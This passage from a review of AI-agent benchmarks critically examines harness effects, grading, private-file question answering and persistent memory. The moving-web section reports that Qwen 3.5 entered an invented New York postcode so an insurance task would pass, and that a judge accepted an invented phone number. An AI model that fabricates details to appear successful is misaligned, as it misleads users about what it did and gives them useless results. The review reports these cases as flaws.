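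Testing with a single harness also doesn't show how models perform in their makers' own agents, which many customers use. NAIL Group added support for Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in April 2026, but the results tables for both were still empty in the mid-2026 documentation. The team also started *HarnessBench* (2026), which runs one model in several harnesses on the ClawBench tasks, but its published leaderboard contained only placeholders. It is separate from Yao and colleagues' *Harness-Bench*.

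Results from another benchmark hint at what such a comparison might show. Yutori's *WeaveBench Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 41.2% in Claude Code and 35.1% in OpenClaw, and GPT-5.5 at 35.1% in Codex CLI and 33.3% in OpenClaw. Claude leads by about two points when both models run in OpenClaw and by about six when each runs in its maker's agent. *WildClawBench* (2026), a separate set of 60 tasks, ranks models in OpenClaw and also compares results across four harnesses.

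### Copies of websites in REAL

The main alternative to live websites is a copy that researchers control. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) provides copies of 11 popular websites and 112 tasks to complete on them. "Staynb" imitates Airbnb, for example, and "Omnizon" imitates Amazon. In one task, the agent must rebook the user's last place in London, provided it is rated at least 4.5 stars, and message the landlord about the earlier stay.

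Prices, availability and dates in the copies never change. Each copy stores its state in the browser, so the grader can compare the state before and after a run. For the London task, the grader could check that the new booking has the right property and dates. Every required value must match exactly. An LLM judge grades answers to questions, and tasks that combine a question with an action must pass both the judge and the state check.

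This makes REAL much easier to repeat than ClawBench. Two systems tested months apart face the same website, and no real booking is at risk. Researchers can also create problems on demand, such as slow pages or a taxi service that can't find a driver, instead of waiting for them to happen on a live website.

But REAL leaves out many of the obstacles that agents met in ClawBench. The user is already logged in, the copies have no CAPTCHAs, and the pages don't change unless a researcher changes them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest in the original tests, at 41.07%. That score isn't comparable with Sonnet 4.6's 33.3% on ClawBench, because the model, the harness and the tasks all differ.

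REAL includes copies of Airbnb, DoorDash and Zillow, and ClawBench has tasks on all three live websites. Running one agent system on matching tasks from both would help measure how much of the difficulty comes from the live web. A system that could book a room on Staynb, REAL's copy of Airbnb, but not on Airbnb itself would probably have trouble with logins, bot defences or unfamiliar pages rather than with booking.

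### Repeating a test on a moving web

A live website can change its layout, show different versions to different visitors or run out of a product. Zhang, Wang and colleagues publish the recordings so that others can check old verdicts, but a recording can't show how a new system would have handled the old page. Comparing systems fairly requires testing them at about the same time, and rerunning an older system would help show how much the websites have changed.

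Regional differences can make a task impossible to complete honestly. Insurify, which compares car insurance, serves only the United States and rejected Alex Green's Toronto postcode. Qwen 3.5 entered a New York postcode instead, completed about forty screens of questions and passed. The quotes would have been useless to a real user in Toronto, but an agent that explained the problem and stopped would have failed.

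The judge can also accept invented information. In a task on the Make-A-Wish charity's website, it passed a Sonnet run even though it noted that the phone number didn't appear in the user's files.

To improve the judge, the researchers tested its instructions on runs that people had already graded and edited them where its verdicts differed from the human ones. They then compared the judge with a human reviewer on all 153 runs for each of two models. The judge and the reviewer agreed on 93.5% of Sonnet's runs. The judge passed 51 and the reviewer passed 53, so there is no sign that the judge favoured its own model.

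The judge and the human agreed on 85.0% of GPT-5.4's runs, but this figure is misleading. The judge passed 10 runs, the human passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so they had no passes in common. A judge that failed every run would have agreed with the human 91.5% of the time. A mistake in matching the two sets of records could also explain the lack of overlap, but either way, the audit gives no reason to trust the judge's passes for GPT-5.4.

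ClawBench's second version, which has 130 tasks, relies less on the judge's reading of a whole recording. According to TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard, the software first checks whether the agent sent the right kind of final request. A judge then decides whether the contents fulfil the instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 in Hermes passed the first check on 54.6% of tasks. Its final score was 44.6% when the judge accepted anything that didn't contradict the instruction, and 24.6% when ambiguous cases counted as failures.

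NAIL Group reports that two runs of the same model under the same judge score within two percentage points of each other. Its example for checking this is DeepSeek V4 Flash, which passed only 3 of 129 tasks. A system that fails almost every task will get a similar score each time, so this example provides little evidence of how stable stronger systems' scores are.

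## Understanding a person's private files with HippoCamp

ClawBench's persona starts every run without accounts or history, but most people who ask an assistant for help have a computer with years of files on it. No search engine has indexed those files, and no web pages link to the important ones. The owner chose the file names, so the current version of a report might be named either "report_final" or "report_reviewed". The answer to a simple question may be spread across a calendar entry, a scanned letter and a voice memo.

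Researchers can't publish somebody's hard drive unedited, because it may contain passport scans, medical letters and messages from friends who never agreed to take part. They can remove the private material from real files, but this may destroy the evidence that a question depends on. Or they can invent the files, but these may be tidier than real ones.

*HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from real files. It was released in April 2026 and has three personas with more than 2,000 files between them, 42.4 GB of data and 581 questions. It tests only question answering, so the systems don't edit files, recall earlier conversations or operate a desktop.

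### Three personas made from many people's files

The team, from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the company Synvo AI, interviewed more than 100 people about how they name, sort and look for files. A contributor's computer qualified only if it held at least 500 user files in at least ten formats and showed at least three months of activity. At least two independent files also had to support each important personal fact, so that answers to questions about it could be checked.

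The team created each fictional persona by merging files from several contributors. The personas are Bei Weiwei, a student who makes videos; Adam Turner, who works in law; and Victoria Anne Clarke, a senior financial analyst. Merging can create contradictions, such as a calendar that puts the persona in two cities on the same day. The team looked for these and fixed them by moving files, removing them or making small edits.

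Contributors gave explicit consent and could withdraw. The team replaced names, addresses and account details with pseudonyms that stay the same throughout a persona's files, and removed hidden data such as GPS coordinates. They kept the folder structure, the order of dates and the references between files, because the questions depend on them. Where private content remained, they recreated it without the identifying details or generated a substitute with an image model. The contributors then checked and approved the result. Because of these replacements, HippoCamp's most personal contents are probably less realistic than its folders.

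Confidentiality also left gaps, since a lawyer can't hand over client contracts. The team filled some of these gaps with rewritten documents from two public benchmarks, FinanceBench and LegalBench-RAG, which creates a risk of contamination. For example, one of Victoria's questions is about what drove Walmart's revenue growth over several quarters, and a model may know part of the answer from its training.

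The 42.4 GB figure says little about how hard the search is. Bei's video files alone make up about 84% of it.

### Factual retention and profiling

*Factual retention* questions ask for something the files state or show. One asks which class a set of notes on the maximum flow problem comes from and how long the course lasts. Of all 581 questions, 354 require only one file, but a question about the length of Bei's last stay in Japan has 111 supporting files.

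*Profiling* questions ask about a habit, a preference or a way of working that no single file states. In one example, the persona copes with stress by running every morning except Wednesday. A training plan and running logs show the routine, and chat messages explain that legal-aid work takes up Wednesdays. Diary entries and a voice memo connect missed runs with tension. A system that reads only the training plan would miss the exception and the reason for it. The published scores imply that there are only 60 profiling questions, 20 for each persona.

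Contributors and expert annotators wrote questions based on needs they might really have. Language models proposed more questions to cover rare file formats and combinations, working from small batches of files along with folder names, dates and sample questions. People then rejected, merged or rewrote these proposals and marked the evidence for each answer. When two annotations conflicted, another reviewer rechecked the files.

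Model-generated questions could favour the systems under test. A model given a few related files will tend to ask about connections that a model can find, and the team used GPT and Gemini models to propose questions and also tested models from both families. Human editing should reduce this bias, but Yang and colleagues don't report how many final questions began as model proposals, or whether systems scored differently on them. They also describe how they checked agreement between annotators but don't give a figure for it.

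### Finding a visa photo

One of Bei's questions is which photo meets the official requirements for a Japanese visa. The system has to find two files, a PDF called "Photograph Standard" in a policy folder and "Id photo_1.jpeg" in an identity folder. Images make up 38.5% of Bei's files, so there are many wrong candidates.

The PDF requires a colour photo of 45 by 45 millimetres, taken from the front, with a white background and no hat. The system has to extract these rules, inspect the photos and check each one against every rule.

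HippoCamp's record for a question lists the smallest set of files that supports the answer. It also gives the location of each piece of evidence, such as a page number or a timestamp, and the reasoning steps that use it. Tags mark which abilities the question requires. A researcher can compare a run with this record to find where it went wrong:

| Stage | What the system must do | An invented example of failure |
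|---|---|---|
| Search | Find the rules and the photo | It never opens the PDF and relies on general knowledge of visa photos |
| Perception | Read the rules and recognise what the photo shows | It opens the right photo but takes the white background for grey |
| Reasoning | Compare the photos with the rules | It notes that a photo shows a hat but recommends it anyway |

The reference answer quotes the size rule but doesn't mention checking the photo's size, so a system that skipped this check could still pass.

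Yang and colleagues count 46,100 annotations, about 79 per question. They sometimes call these "trajectories", but each question has only one annotated trajectory, usually with five to eight reasoning steps. The total must therefore include much smaller items, such as individual labels and pointers to evidence.

The benchmark also scores which files a system retrieved or cited. *Precision* is the share of those files that are in the annotated set, *recall* is the share of the annotated set that the system found, and F1 combines them:

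F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a system returns the PDF, the correct photo and two wrong photos, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. These scores cover only whole files, so a system that opens the right 200-page report but reads the wrong page still gets full credit for finding it.

### Results by type of system

Yang and colleagues tested four types of system. Plain retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fetches the passages most similar to the question and gives them to a model, which answers once. A variant, Self-RAG, also checks whether the passages are relevant. Search agents, here ReAct and Search-R1, alternate between searching and reasoning. Terminal agents explore a copy of the file system with commands. ChatGPT's agent mode is a commercial product with its own tools.

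| System | Profiling accuracy | Factual accuracy | Annotated files found | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 26.7% | 27.6% | 69.3% | 5 seconds |
| Self-RAG | 10.0% | 25.3% | 61.3% | 75 seconds |
| ReAct, Qwen3 | 13.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 8 minutes |
| ReAct, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.0% | 35.1% | 74.5% | 14 seconds |
| Search-R1 | 5.0% | 24.8% | 54.2% | 12 seconds |
| Terminal agent, Qwen3 | 16.7% | 11.1% | 19.3% | 69 seconds |
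| Terminal agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 21.7% | 31.5% | 33 seconds |
| Terminal agent, GPT-5.2 | 30.0% | 45.7% | 43.6% | 2 minutes |
| ChatGPT agent mode | 48.3% | 56.8% | 28.9% | 13 minutes |

The factual scores in this table give every question equal weight. Nanyang Technological University's *HippoCamp* project page lists ChatGPT's factual accuracy as 62.8%, which differs from the table because the page gives each persona equal weight and Adam has relatively few questions.

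The best profiling score, 48.3%, is 29 correct answers out of 60, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 61%. ChatGPT is probably ahead of the other systems on profiling, but the order below it is uncertain, since GPT-5.2 in a terminal answered 18 questions correctly and Standard RAG answered 16. All the named models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Yang and colleagues left out Claude Sonnet 4.5 because its agent couldn't connect to the files reliably, which is little evidence of how well the model understands them.

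ChatGPT answered 90.3% of Adam's factual questions correctly, 67.0% of Victoria's and only 31.2% of Bei's. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how clearly the files are organised and how many people appear in them. They may be right, but the types of file also differ. About two thirds of Bei's files are images, video or audio, while Adam's and Victoria's are mostly documents. The personas differ in so many ways that we can't tell from three of them which difference matters. The average score therefore isn't a reliable guide to accuracy on the files of a user unlike these three.

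The judge, GPT-4o, compares each answer with the reference answer and returns yes or no, plus a score from 0 to 5. It doesn't receive the evidence and is told to accept extra details that don't conflict with the reference, so an invented detail about someone's habits could pass. OpenAI made the judge and the models in the two highest-scoring systems, so the judge might favour those systems. People audited a sample of the verdicts, but Yang and colleagues don't report how often the auditors agreed with the judge. They also write that the systems perform far below humans, but they don't report any human scores.

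### Where each design fails

Yang and colleagues compare four systems on the question "Based on my records, what do I usually do each week for my health?" The evidence is spread across calendar entries, running logs, photos, voice memos, notes and emails. Standard RAG retrieved a Walmart annual report, probably because it contains the word "health". Search-R1 gave generic health advice even though relevant files were available. GPT-5.2 in a terminal invented a file called "Health_Journal_2024_Q4.txt" and then reported that it couldn't open it. ChatGPT found real health records but described a pet's routine as the user's own.

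The team presents these as recurring failures but doesn't count how often each occurs. The file scores provide broader evidence. Standard RAG found 69% of the annotated files but answered only 27.5% of all questions correctly, so most of its errors come after it finds the right file. It may have fetched the wrong passage, misread the right one or failed to combine it with others.

The terminal agents more often failed to find the files at all. Their five commands listed files, showed their attributes, or returned their text, an image or the original data. None searched inside files, so the agents had to choose what to open mainly from names, folders and dates. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 74.5% of the annotated files in ReAct, which had a search index, but 31.5% in the terminal. Its overall accuracy was 33.6% in ReAct and 22.0% in the terminal. The model was the same, so the harness probably explains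 most of the difference.

The model matters too. In the same terminal harness, GPT-5.2 answered 44.1% of all questions correctly, twice as many as Gemini. But GPT-5.2 didn't run in ReAct, so we don't know whether it would also benefit from a search index. The Qwen results don't answer this either, because the paper and the project page differ on which Qwen model ran in which system. ChatGPT's agent mode changes both the model and the harness, so we can't tell how much each contributed to its lead.

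On profiling questions, no system found more than about a fifth of the annotated files on average, yet ChatGPT answered almost half of the questions correctly. Yang and colleagues suggest that models sometimes answer from what they learned in training when they haven't found the evidence. A model could have learned Walmart's revenue that way, but is less likely to have learned an invented student's weekly routine. A habit may show up in dozens of files, so a system might need only a few of them to identify it. ChatGPT may also have read files that it didn't cite.

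The HippoCamp team's main conclusion is that perception is the most common bottleneck and that it limits profiling in particular. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a system's "perception accuracy" is its share of correct final answers on questions tagged as requiring perception, averaged over content types. A system that never finds a video therefore gets a low score even if it could have understood the video perfectly.

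The profiling and factual columns in that analysis also appear to be swapped. Search-R1 scores 5.0% on profiling in the main results, but in this analysis the 5.0% appears under factual retention. If the columns are swapped, perception-tagged questions are the hardest group for all nine systems on factual retention and the easiest for eight of the nine on profiling. The annotations could still support a proper diagnosis if someone compared individual runs with them.

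### Seven models and four harnesses on office files

*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the crossed comparison that HippoCamp lacks. It avoids the privacy problem by using invented workers. Language models designed folder structures for five office roles, a crawler filled them with public documents, and models wrote matching emails and meeting notes, for a total of 20,476 files in 74 formats. The tasks are more realistic than the files, because 25 people based all 388 tasks on workflows that staff at the Chinese company ByteDance had described.

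Unlike HippoCamp, most tasks require a finished product, such as a report or an updated spreadsheet. The benchmark's website, also titled *Workspace-Bench 1.0*, lists six abilities the tasks test. One is lineage tracing, which means working out which file is a later version of another or derives from it. Each task has about 19 yes-or-no checks, which a judge agent applies using ByteDance's model Seed-2.0-Lite. The scores below are the percentages of checks passed on a representative subset of 100 tasks:

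| Model | Hermes | OpenClaw | DeepAgents | Codex | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 61.0 | 53.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 50.9 | 55.6 | 39.4 | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 52.6 | 44.1 | 45.0 | 42.7 | 46.1 |
| Kimi-2.5 | 49.1 | 44.5 | 41.6 | 46.9 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.3 | 47.1 | 36.2 | 47.7 | 43.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.1 | 31.6 | 37.2 | 31.9 | 32.0 |
| Grok-4.3 | 36.2 | 34.4 | 13.8 | 36.9 | 30.3 |

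GLM-5.1 ranks first in every harness, but the order of the other models depends on the harness. MiniMax, for example, is second in Hermes and DeepAgents but fifth in OpenClaw and Codex. DeepAgents produced both the highest and the lowest score in the experiment, with GLM almost 8 points above what the averages predict and Grok more than 12 points below.

A calculation from these scores attributes 74% of the variation to the model, 6% to the harness and 20% to the interaction between them. Some of the interaction is probably chance, because the table gives only one result for each pairing of model and harness. As in the earlier crossed comparisons, the model's share is large partly because the seven models vary widely in ability.

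Tang and colleagues conclude that the harness matters little for powerful models but helps weaker ones. The table gives only limited support for this. Grok's scores differ by 23 points across the harnesses and GLM's by 8. Without DeepAgents, however, Grok has the smallest range of any model, at 2.5 points.

A task is finished only when every check passes, and no pairing achieved this on more than 16 of the 100 tasks. Twenty human experts passed 80.7% of the checks, but they could also use AI agents, so this score doesn't show how well people do alone.

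### Choosing between documents, tables and file links

*WorkSurface-Bench* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) used the same 100-task subset to study the earlier decision of where to look. An analyst might ask which files feed an inventory report and what shipping cost in total. A document search can't add up the shipping costs, and a table of costs doesn't show which files the report uses. For the benchmark's 1,151 questions, released in July 2026, agents had separate tools for searching documents, querying tables and following a graph of dependencies between files.

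The *route* score compares the sources an agent used with those the question requires, using the same F1 formula as HippoCamp. If a question needs the tables and the graph but the agent also searches the documents, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and the route score is 0.8. Separate scores measure whether the agent reached the required evidence and whether its answer was correct.

No LLM judge is involved in grading. The reference answers come from database queries, exact passages in documents and annotated file links. But most numerical answers count as correct if they are within 5% of the reference, so an agent could be off by $40,000 on a sales total of $800,000 and still pass.

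Four models ran in the same simple harness, with up to eight tool turns per question. The researchers compared three conditions: the agent chose its own sources, it received the names of the right sources but kept all its tools, or it received the names and only the matching tools. Each cell shows the route score, then the answer score:

| Model | Own choice | Sources named | Only the right tools |
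|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70.4 / 48.7 | 84.0 / 58.6 | 98.7 / 56.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.1 / 67.9 | 81.0 / 65.7 | 99.7 / 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.5 / 76.0 | 98.0 / 78.8 | 99.8 / 75.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.4 / 63.8 | 86.1 / 68.1 | 99.6 / 61.9 |

The route scores in the last column are high largely because the agents had no wrong tools to use. The answer scores are more informative. Agents that could look only in the right places still lost 25% to 44% of the available credit. This is better evidence of where failures occur than HippoCamp's ability tags, because the researchers changed one step and measured the effect on the rest.

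Naming the sources improved the answers of three models, and the small drop for DeepSeek could be due to chance. Removing the other tools then made runs cheaper but lowered GPT-5.5's answer score by 6.3 points. A developer who hides seemingly irrelevant tools to save money should therefore check that the answers don't get worse.

The remaining difficulty is often combining sources. When Gemini and GPT-5.5 chose their own sources, both scored about 83% on questions that needed only documents and 86% on those that needed only tables. On questions that needed more than one source, Gemini scored 70.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 38.9%. Both ran in the same harness, so the gap might differ in another.

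The selection of questions may also have favoured the tested models. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Gemini screened 2,000 candidate questions, and each of the 1,151 that remained had passed at least two of the three screenings. Liang and colleagues had three people check 200 of these, and at least two of the three approved each question. That is good evidence that the questions are sound, but it doesn't show whether the screening removed sound questions that the models found confusing. One of the five office workers accounts for 595 of the questions, so the overall scores depend heavily on how well a system handles that worker's files.

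## Remembering a user over months of conversation

Much of what an assistant could learn about a person comes up only once in conversation, so the harness has to select what to keep before anyone knows which remarks will matter. In the flight example, the user mentioned the aisle seat two months before the booking. A benchmark for persistent memory therefore needs a long history, a later request, and a way to tell whether the history made a difference.

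### Five kinds of question about two house moves

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests memory with 500 questions, each with its own invented history of chats between a user and an assistant. A language model proposed questions and people rewrote them. A model then played both sides of a conversation that revealed the fact needed for the answer in passing. For example, a user mentions having just bought a car while asking about insurance. People edited these conversations, and software inserted them among unrelated ones. The shorter histories have about 115,000 tokens and the longer ones about 1.5 million.

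Suppose an invented user, Priya, moves house twice in one year. In January, she asks for help with a letter to Leeds council about missed bin collections. In April, she asks whom to notify about a new address, because she moved to Bristol on the 1st. In September, she asks about Scottish tax codes, having moved to Glasgow on the 15th. LongMemEval's five abilities would then require the following:

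| Ability | Question | Answer | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting information | What did I complain to Leeds council about? | Missed bin collections | One detail from one chat |
| Reasoning across sessions | How many cities have I lived in this year? | Three | All three chats |
| Reasoning about time | How long did I live in Bristol? | Five and a half months | Both moving dates |
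| Updating knowledge | Which city do I live in? | Glasgow | The latest address |
| Abstaining | What rent did I pay in Cardiff? | Priya never mentioned living there | Recognition that the history has no answer |

A memory design can help with one of these and hurt another. If the harness keeps a single "home city" field and overwrites it, the system can report that Priya lives in Glasgow but can't count the cities she has lived in. If the harness keeps every statement, her earlier cities are preserved, but a search for her home returns three cities.

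In August 2024, Wu and colleagues had people type short histories into two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze, then ask 97 of the questions in a new session. With GPT-4o as the model, ChatGPT answered 58% correctly and Coze 33%. GPT-4o answered 92% correctly when given the whole history, so the assistants' memory software probably caused most of the drop in accuracy. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts, while Coze often missed facts the user mentioned only indirectly.

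### Recall without action

If the history fits in the model's context, a system can answer these questions without any persistent memory. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61% this way on the 115,000-token histories, compared with 87% when it received only the relevant chats. But some newer models accept a million tokens, so a high score on these shorter histories may mainly show that a model reads long texts well.

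The questions also make it clear which fact to look for, as in "Which city do I live in?" If the user instead says "Order me some dinner", the system has to realise that it needs an address, find the one in Glasgow and enter it in the order.

*Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that published scores for memory systems on LongMemEval range from 68% to 85%, and that every target is a fact someone explicitly stated. One of the seven question types asks for advice that fits the user's tastes, but the system still only has to write an answer.

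### Ordering for a user whose tastes change

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests memory through purchases and bookings. Its team includes researchers from the Chinese company Meituan and is separate from the one behind BrowseComp-Plus. The benchmark extends the original VitaBench, used in the crossed comparison of four models, from single tasks to sequences of 10 to 20 tasks for the same user. Its 819 tasks involve 56 invented users and cover deliveries, local shops and services, and travel.

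People wrote a profile and about 41 preferences for each user, such as half-sugar drinks or hotel rooms with windows. A language model then generated histories from which a system could infer these preferences, and people reviewed the histories. They contain chats as well as logs of searches, orders and reviews. On average, a user's history covers 4.3 years and 2,093 events, of which 221 are purchases. About a fifth of the events are misleading or irrelevant, such as an order placed for someone else.

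Preferences also change between tasks. One user orders a mango drink, then says that fruit teas have become too sweet and that only watermelon still tastes refreshing. A system that orders mango after that is using an outdated preference. Other preferences end without the user saying so, such as a liking for light meals during an illness.

Each task has its own catalogue, designed to contain exactly one product that satisfies both the request and the user's preferences. Software adds products that almost qualify, including some that match the request but violate a preference. It gives these products well-known brands and high ratings, so a system that ignores the history will usually pick a wrong one.

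GPT-4.1 plays the user and judges each run against a list of yes-or-no requirements. The simulated user doesn't know the preferences and replies "whatever" or "you decide" when asked about them, so the system has to get them from the history.

In one task, a user asks for a bowl of *tong sui*, a sweet soup, in Cantonese style and at room temperature. The rubric has seven requirements, including two that aren't in the request: the soup must contain durian, and the shop's rating must be at least 4.3. Two shops sell the same durian soup, one rated 5.0 and the other 4.0. A system that chooses the lower-rated shop meets six of the seven requirements but scores zero, though a real user might have been happy with the soup.

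Proactive tasks require a system to notice that it lacks information. In one task, the user prefers high-caffeine coffee in the morning and low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon. They ask for a coffee to help them stay alert in a meeting on the 26th, but don't give the time. The system should ask when the meeting is. The meeting is in the afternoon, so the rubric requires low-caffeine coffee delivered to the workplace. But the rubric has no item for asking about the time, so a system that guessed low-caffeine would apparently pass.

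Proactive tasks are much harder than the others. Anthropic's Claude models averaged 46.0% on personalised tasks and 27.4% on proactive ones, and DeepSeek's models averaged 44.1% and 27.8%. The personalised-task figures match the models' averages on the main leaderboard. If that leaderboard includes proactive tasks, their lower scores pull those averages down, and the true gap is wider.

### When memory replaces the full history

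Chen and colleagues ran each model in three conditions. In the first, the model received the user's entire history. In the second, the model rewrote a summary of at most about 4,096 tokens after each new batch of history, and could consult only that summary during tasks. In the third, the harness cut the history into 512-token passages and retrieved up to eight that resembled the request. These are some of the average scores over four attempts, in percent:

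| Model | Full history | Rewritten summary | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3 | 45.4 | 43.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, with reasoning | 47.4 | 42.8 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5 | 44.1 | 42.1 | 41.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, without reasoning | 42.8 | 42.6 | 40.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39.6 | 41.2 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1 | 37.8 | 32.0 |
| o4-mini | 21.0 | 27.0 | 26.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.0 | 23.1 | 20.5 |

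Retrieval lowered 17 of the 27 scores and the summary lowered 13, so the researchers' conclusion that most models do worse with memory holds only for retrieval. The six strongest configurations lost points with both kinds of memory, while many weaker ones gained. Weaker models probably miss details in a long history, a problem that a short summary avoids.

The memory replaced the full history, so the experiment measures what a system loses or gains from a shorter version of the same information. The results don't show that a system would be better off without memory, because a system with neither the memory nor the history would know nothing about the user.

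For Opus 4.6, the summary mainly made results less consistent. With the summary, the model solved 64.5% of tasks at least once in four attempts, close to the 66.4% it solved with the full history. But the share it solved in all four attempts fell from 33.7% to 25.9%.

Memory design can also reverse a ranking. Doubao scored higher with reasoning than without it when given the full history, but almost seven points lower when given only retrieved passages. A leaderboard that used only one of these designs would therefore mislead readers about whether to switch reasoning on.

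The soup order shows how retrieval can fail. The passages that resembled the request mentioned durian but not the user's minimum rating, because that preference came from other orders. The system chose the shop rated 4.0 without checking its rating. It succeeded at the same task when it was given the summary or the full history.

But better memory alone wouldn't solve most of the remaining tasks. Even when given the correct preferences for each task, Claude models averaged only 51.2% and DeepSeek models 52.7%. Many failures therefore happen after the system has the information it needs, for example because it chooses a popular product over one that suits the user.

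### The same memory inside another harness

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SubtleMemory*, examine how systems handle several memories about the same subject. They wrote 1,522 questions and requests about ten invented histories, each with about 212,000 tokens. The related memories fall into three groups, which the table illustrates with invented examples about furnishing a home:

| Relation | What the user said in different chats | What a good answer does |
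|---|---|---|
| Complementary | She wants oak furniture. She wants pale walls. | Uses both |
| Nuanced | She likes plain rooms at home. She likes bright colours at work. | Picks the one that fits the request |
| Contradictory | She loves carpets. She can't stand carpets. | Points out the conflict or asks |

Three memory programs, Mem0, MemOS and EverMemOS, ran both on their own and as plug-ins for OpenClaw, the harness from the first ClawBench experiment. The same model wrote the answers in both cases:

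| Memory and answering model | On its own | In OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 69.0% | 71.3% |
| EverMemOS, GPT-5.4 | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| MemOS, GPT-5.4 | 56.8% | 56.5% |
| Mem0, gpt-oss-120b | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| EverMemOS, gpt-oss-120b | 60.4% | 59.8% |
| MemOS, gpt-oss-120b | 52.2% | 47.8% |

OpenClaw's own memory scored 62.5% with GPT-5.4, so replacing it with Mem0 added almost nine points. Moving a memory program into OpenClaw had a smaller effect on total scores. MemOS's total changed little with GPT-5.4, but its score rose by 7.2 points on complementary memories and fell by 8.0 on contradictory ones. With either model, all three programs did worse on contradictory memories inside OpenClaw than on their own, although some of the drops were tiny.

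Wang and colleagues attribute these differences to how the harness organises the context. When a memory program runs on its own, its output goes into one context together with the instructions for answering. OpenClaw loads the same instructions from separate files and builds the rest of the context in its own way. The comparison changes all of this at once, so it can't show which change matters.

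A second test also suggests that the harness affects how a model uses stored memories. The researchers gave each system the exact records it had stored from the relevant chats, then counted only questions that GPT-5.4 could answer from the original chats. On contradictory memories, the system with Mem0 answered 69% of these questions when Mem0 ran alone and 27% when it ran in OpenClaw. Mem0 stored the records in both cases, so the drop probably reflects how OpenClaw passes chats to Mem0 or presents the records to the model. The researchers instead treat these scores as a measure of what the memory preserved.

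Results also depend on the instructions. With one user's relevant chats in its context, gpt-oss-120b handled 11% of the contradictory cases correctly under general instructions and 42% when explicitly instructed to look for conflicts.

Priya's moves show why the arrangement of retrieved memories can change an answer. A search for her address might return "moved to Bristol" above "moved to Glasgow" because it resembles the query more closely. Without dates, the model can't tell which is current. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) reports this problem in tasks where an earlier fact had changed. The retrieved passages contained the latest value in 55 runs, but the agent acted on it in only 30. In the other 25, the agent sometimes used the old value, averaged the two or asked the user. Adding dates and marking conflicts might therefore help even if the harness retrieves the same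 memories.

### Testing the memory or testing the whole task

A wrong answer can come from a bad memory system or from a model that misuses a good one. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by giving every memory system the same reader, a model that answers from whatever the memory system returns. The benchmark shares its name and lead author with LongMemEval, but it tests what a system has learned from using websites rather than what it remembers about a user.

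A memory system in this benchmark needs only an *Insert* function, which takes in a recording of an earlier run, and a *Query* function, which returns material for a question. The benchmark inserts either 100 recordings (25 million tokens in total) or about 500 (115 million tokens), one after another. Then it asks one of 451 questions, cuts the returned material to at most 200,000 tokens and passes it to the reader. Since only the memory system changes, a higher score means that it gave that reader more useful evidence.

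The strongest existing retrieval system reached 48.5%. OpenAI's Codex, searching the recordings as files, reached 69.3% but took about three minutes per question. The team's version of this approach, with added instructions and search scripts, scored 72.5% and was 32% faster.

Even when every memory is tested with the same reader, the choice of reader influences which memory looks best. In a preliminary test, GPT-5.4-mini answered 65% of questions from complete recordings that contained the evidence, and 86% from short excerpts around the evidence with added notes. A reader that handles long material better might gain less from a memory that selects carefully. To find out, researchers would need to test several readers with each of several memories, as with models and harnesses.

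He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, take the opposite approach with MemoryArena. They score whole chains of tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent might buy a camera in one session and have to buy a lens that fits it in the next. Other chains involve planning a group trip, narrowing down a web search, or proving results in mathematics and physics.

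The benchmark reports the share of completed steps as well as the success rate. For shopping and travel, success means that the whole result is right. For search, mathematics and physics, it means that the final answer is right. These are some of the success rates with GPT-5-mini as the acting model:

| Memory | Shopping | Group travel | Web search | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
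| Full history | 1% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 50% |
| Mem0 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 18% | 25% |
| Letta | 0% | 0% | 16% | 11% | 45% |
| Retrieval by shared words | 0% | 0% | 28% | 18% | 40% |
| Retrieval by meaning | 0% | 0% | 23% | 25% | 50% |

He and colleagues contrast these low scores with the near-perfect results that memory systems achieve on older recall tests. But a chain is hard to complete even with good memory. With the full history, GPT-5-mini completed 58% of the shopping steps. If it had a 58% chance on each of six independent purchases, it would complete all six only about 4% of the time. The group-travel scores are even less informative about memory, because every system scored zero.

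Web search provides clearer evidence. A single search session can produce more than 120,000 tokens, and almost every memory or retrieval system beat the full history on this task. The researchers report a similar benefit for mathematics and physics, but in their table all five dedicated memory systems scored below the full history in both subjects. There are only 40 mathematics and 20 physics problems, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

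LongMemEval-V2 helps developers choose a memory program, while MemoryArena tests whether a finished system can complete a long project. If a system scores low on MemoryArena, however, its developers have to read the trajectories to find out whether the memory or the model caused the failures.

### True memories that distort tool calls

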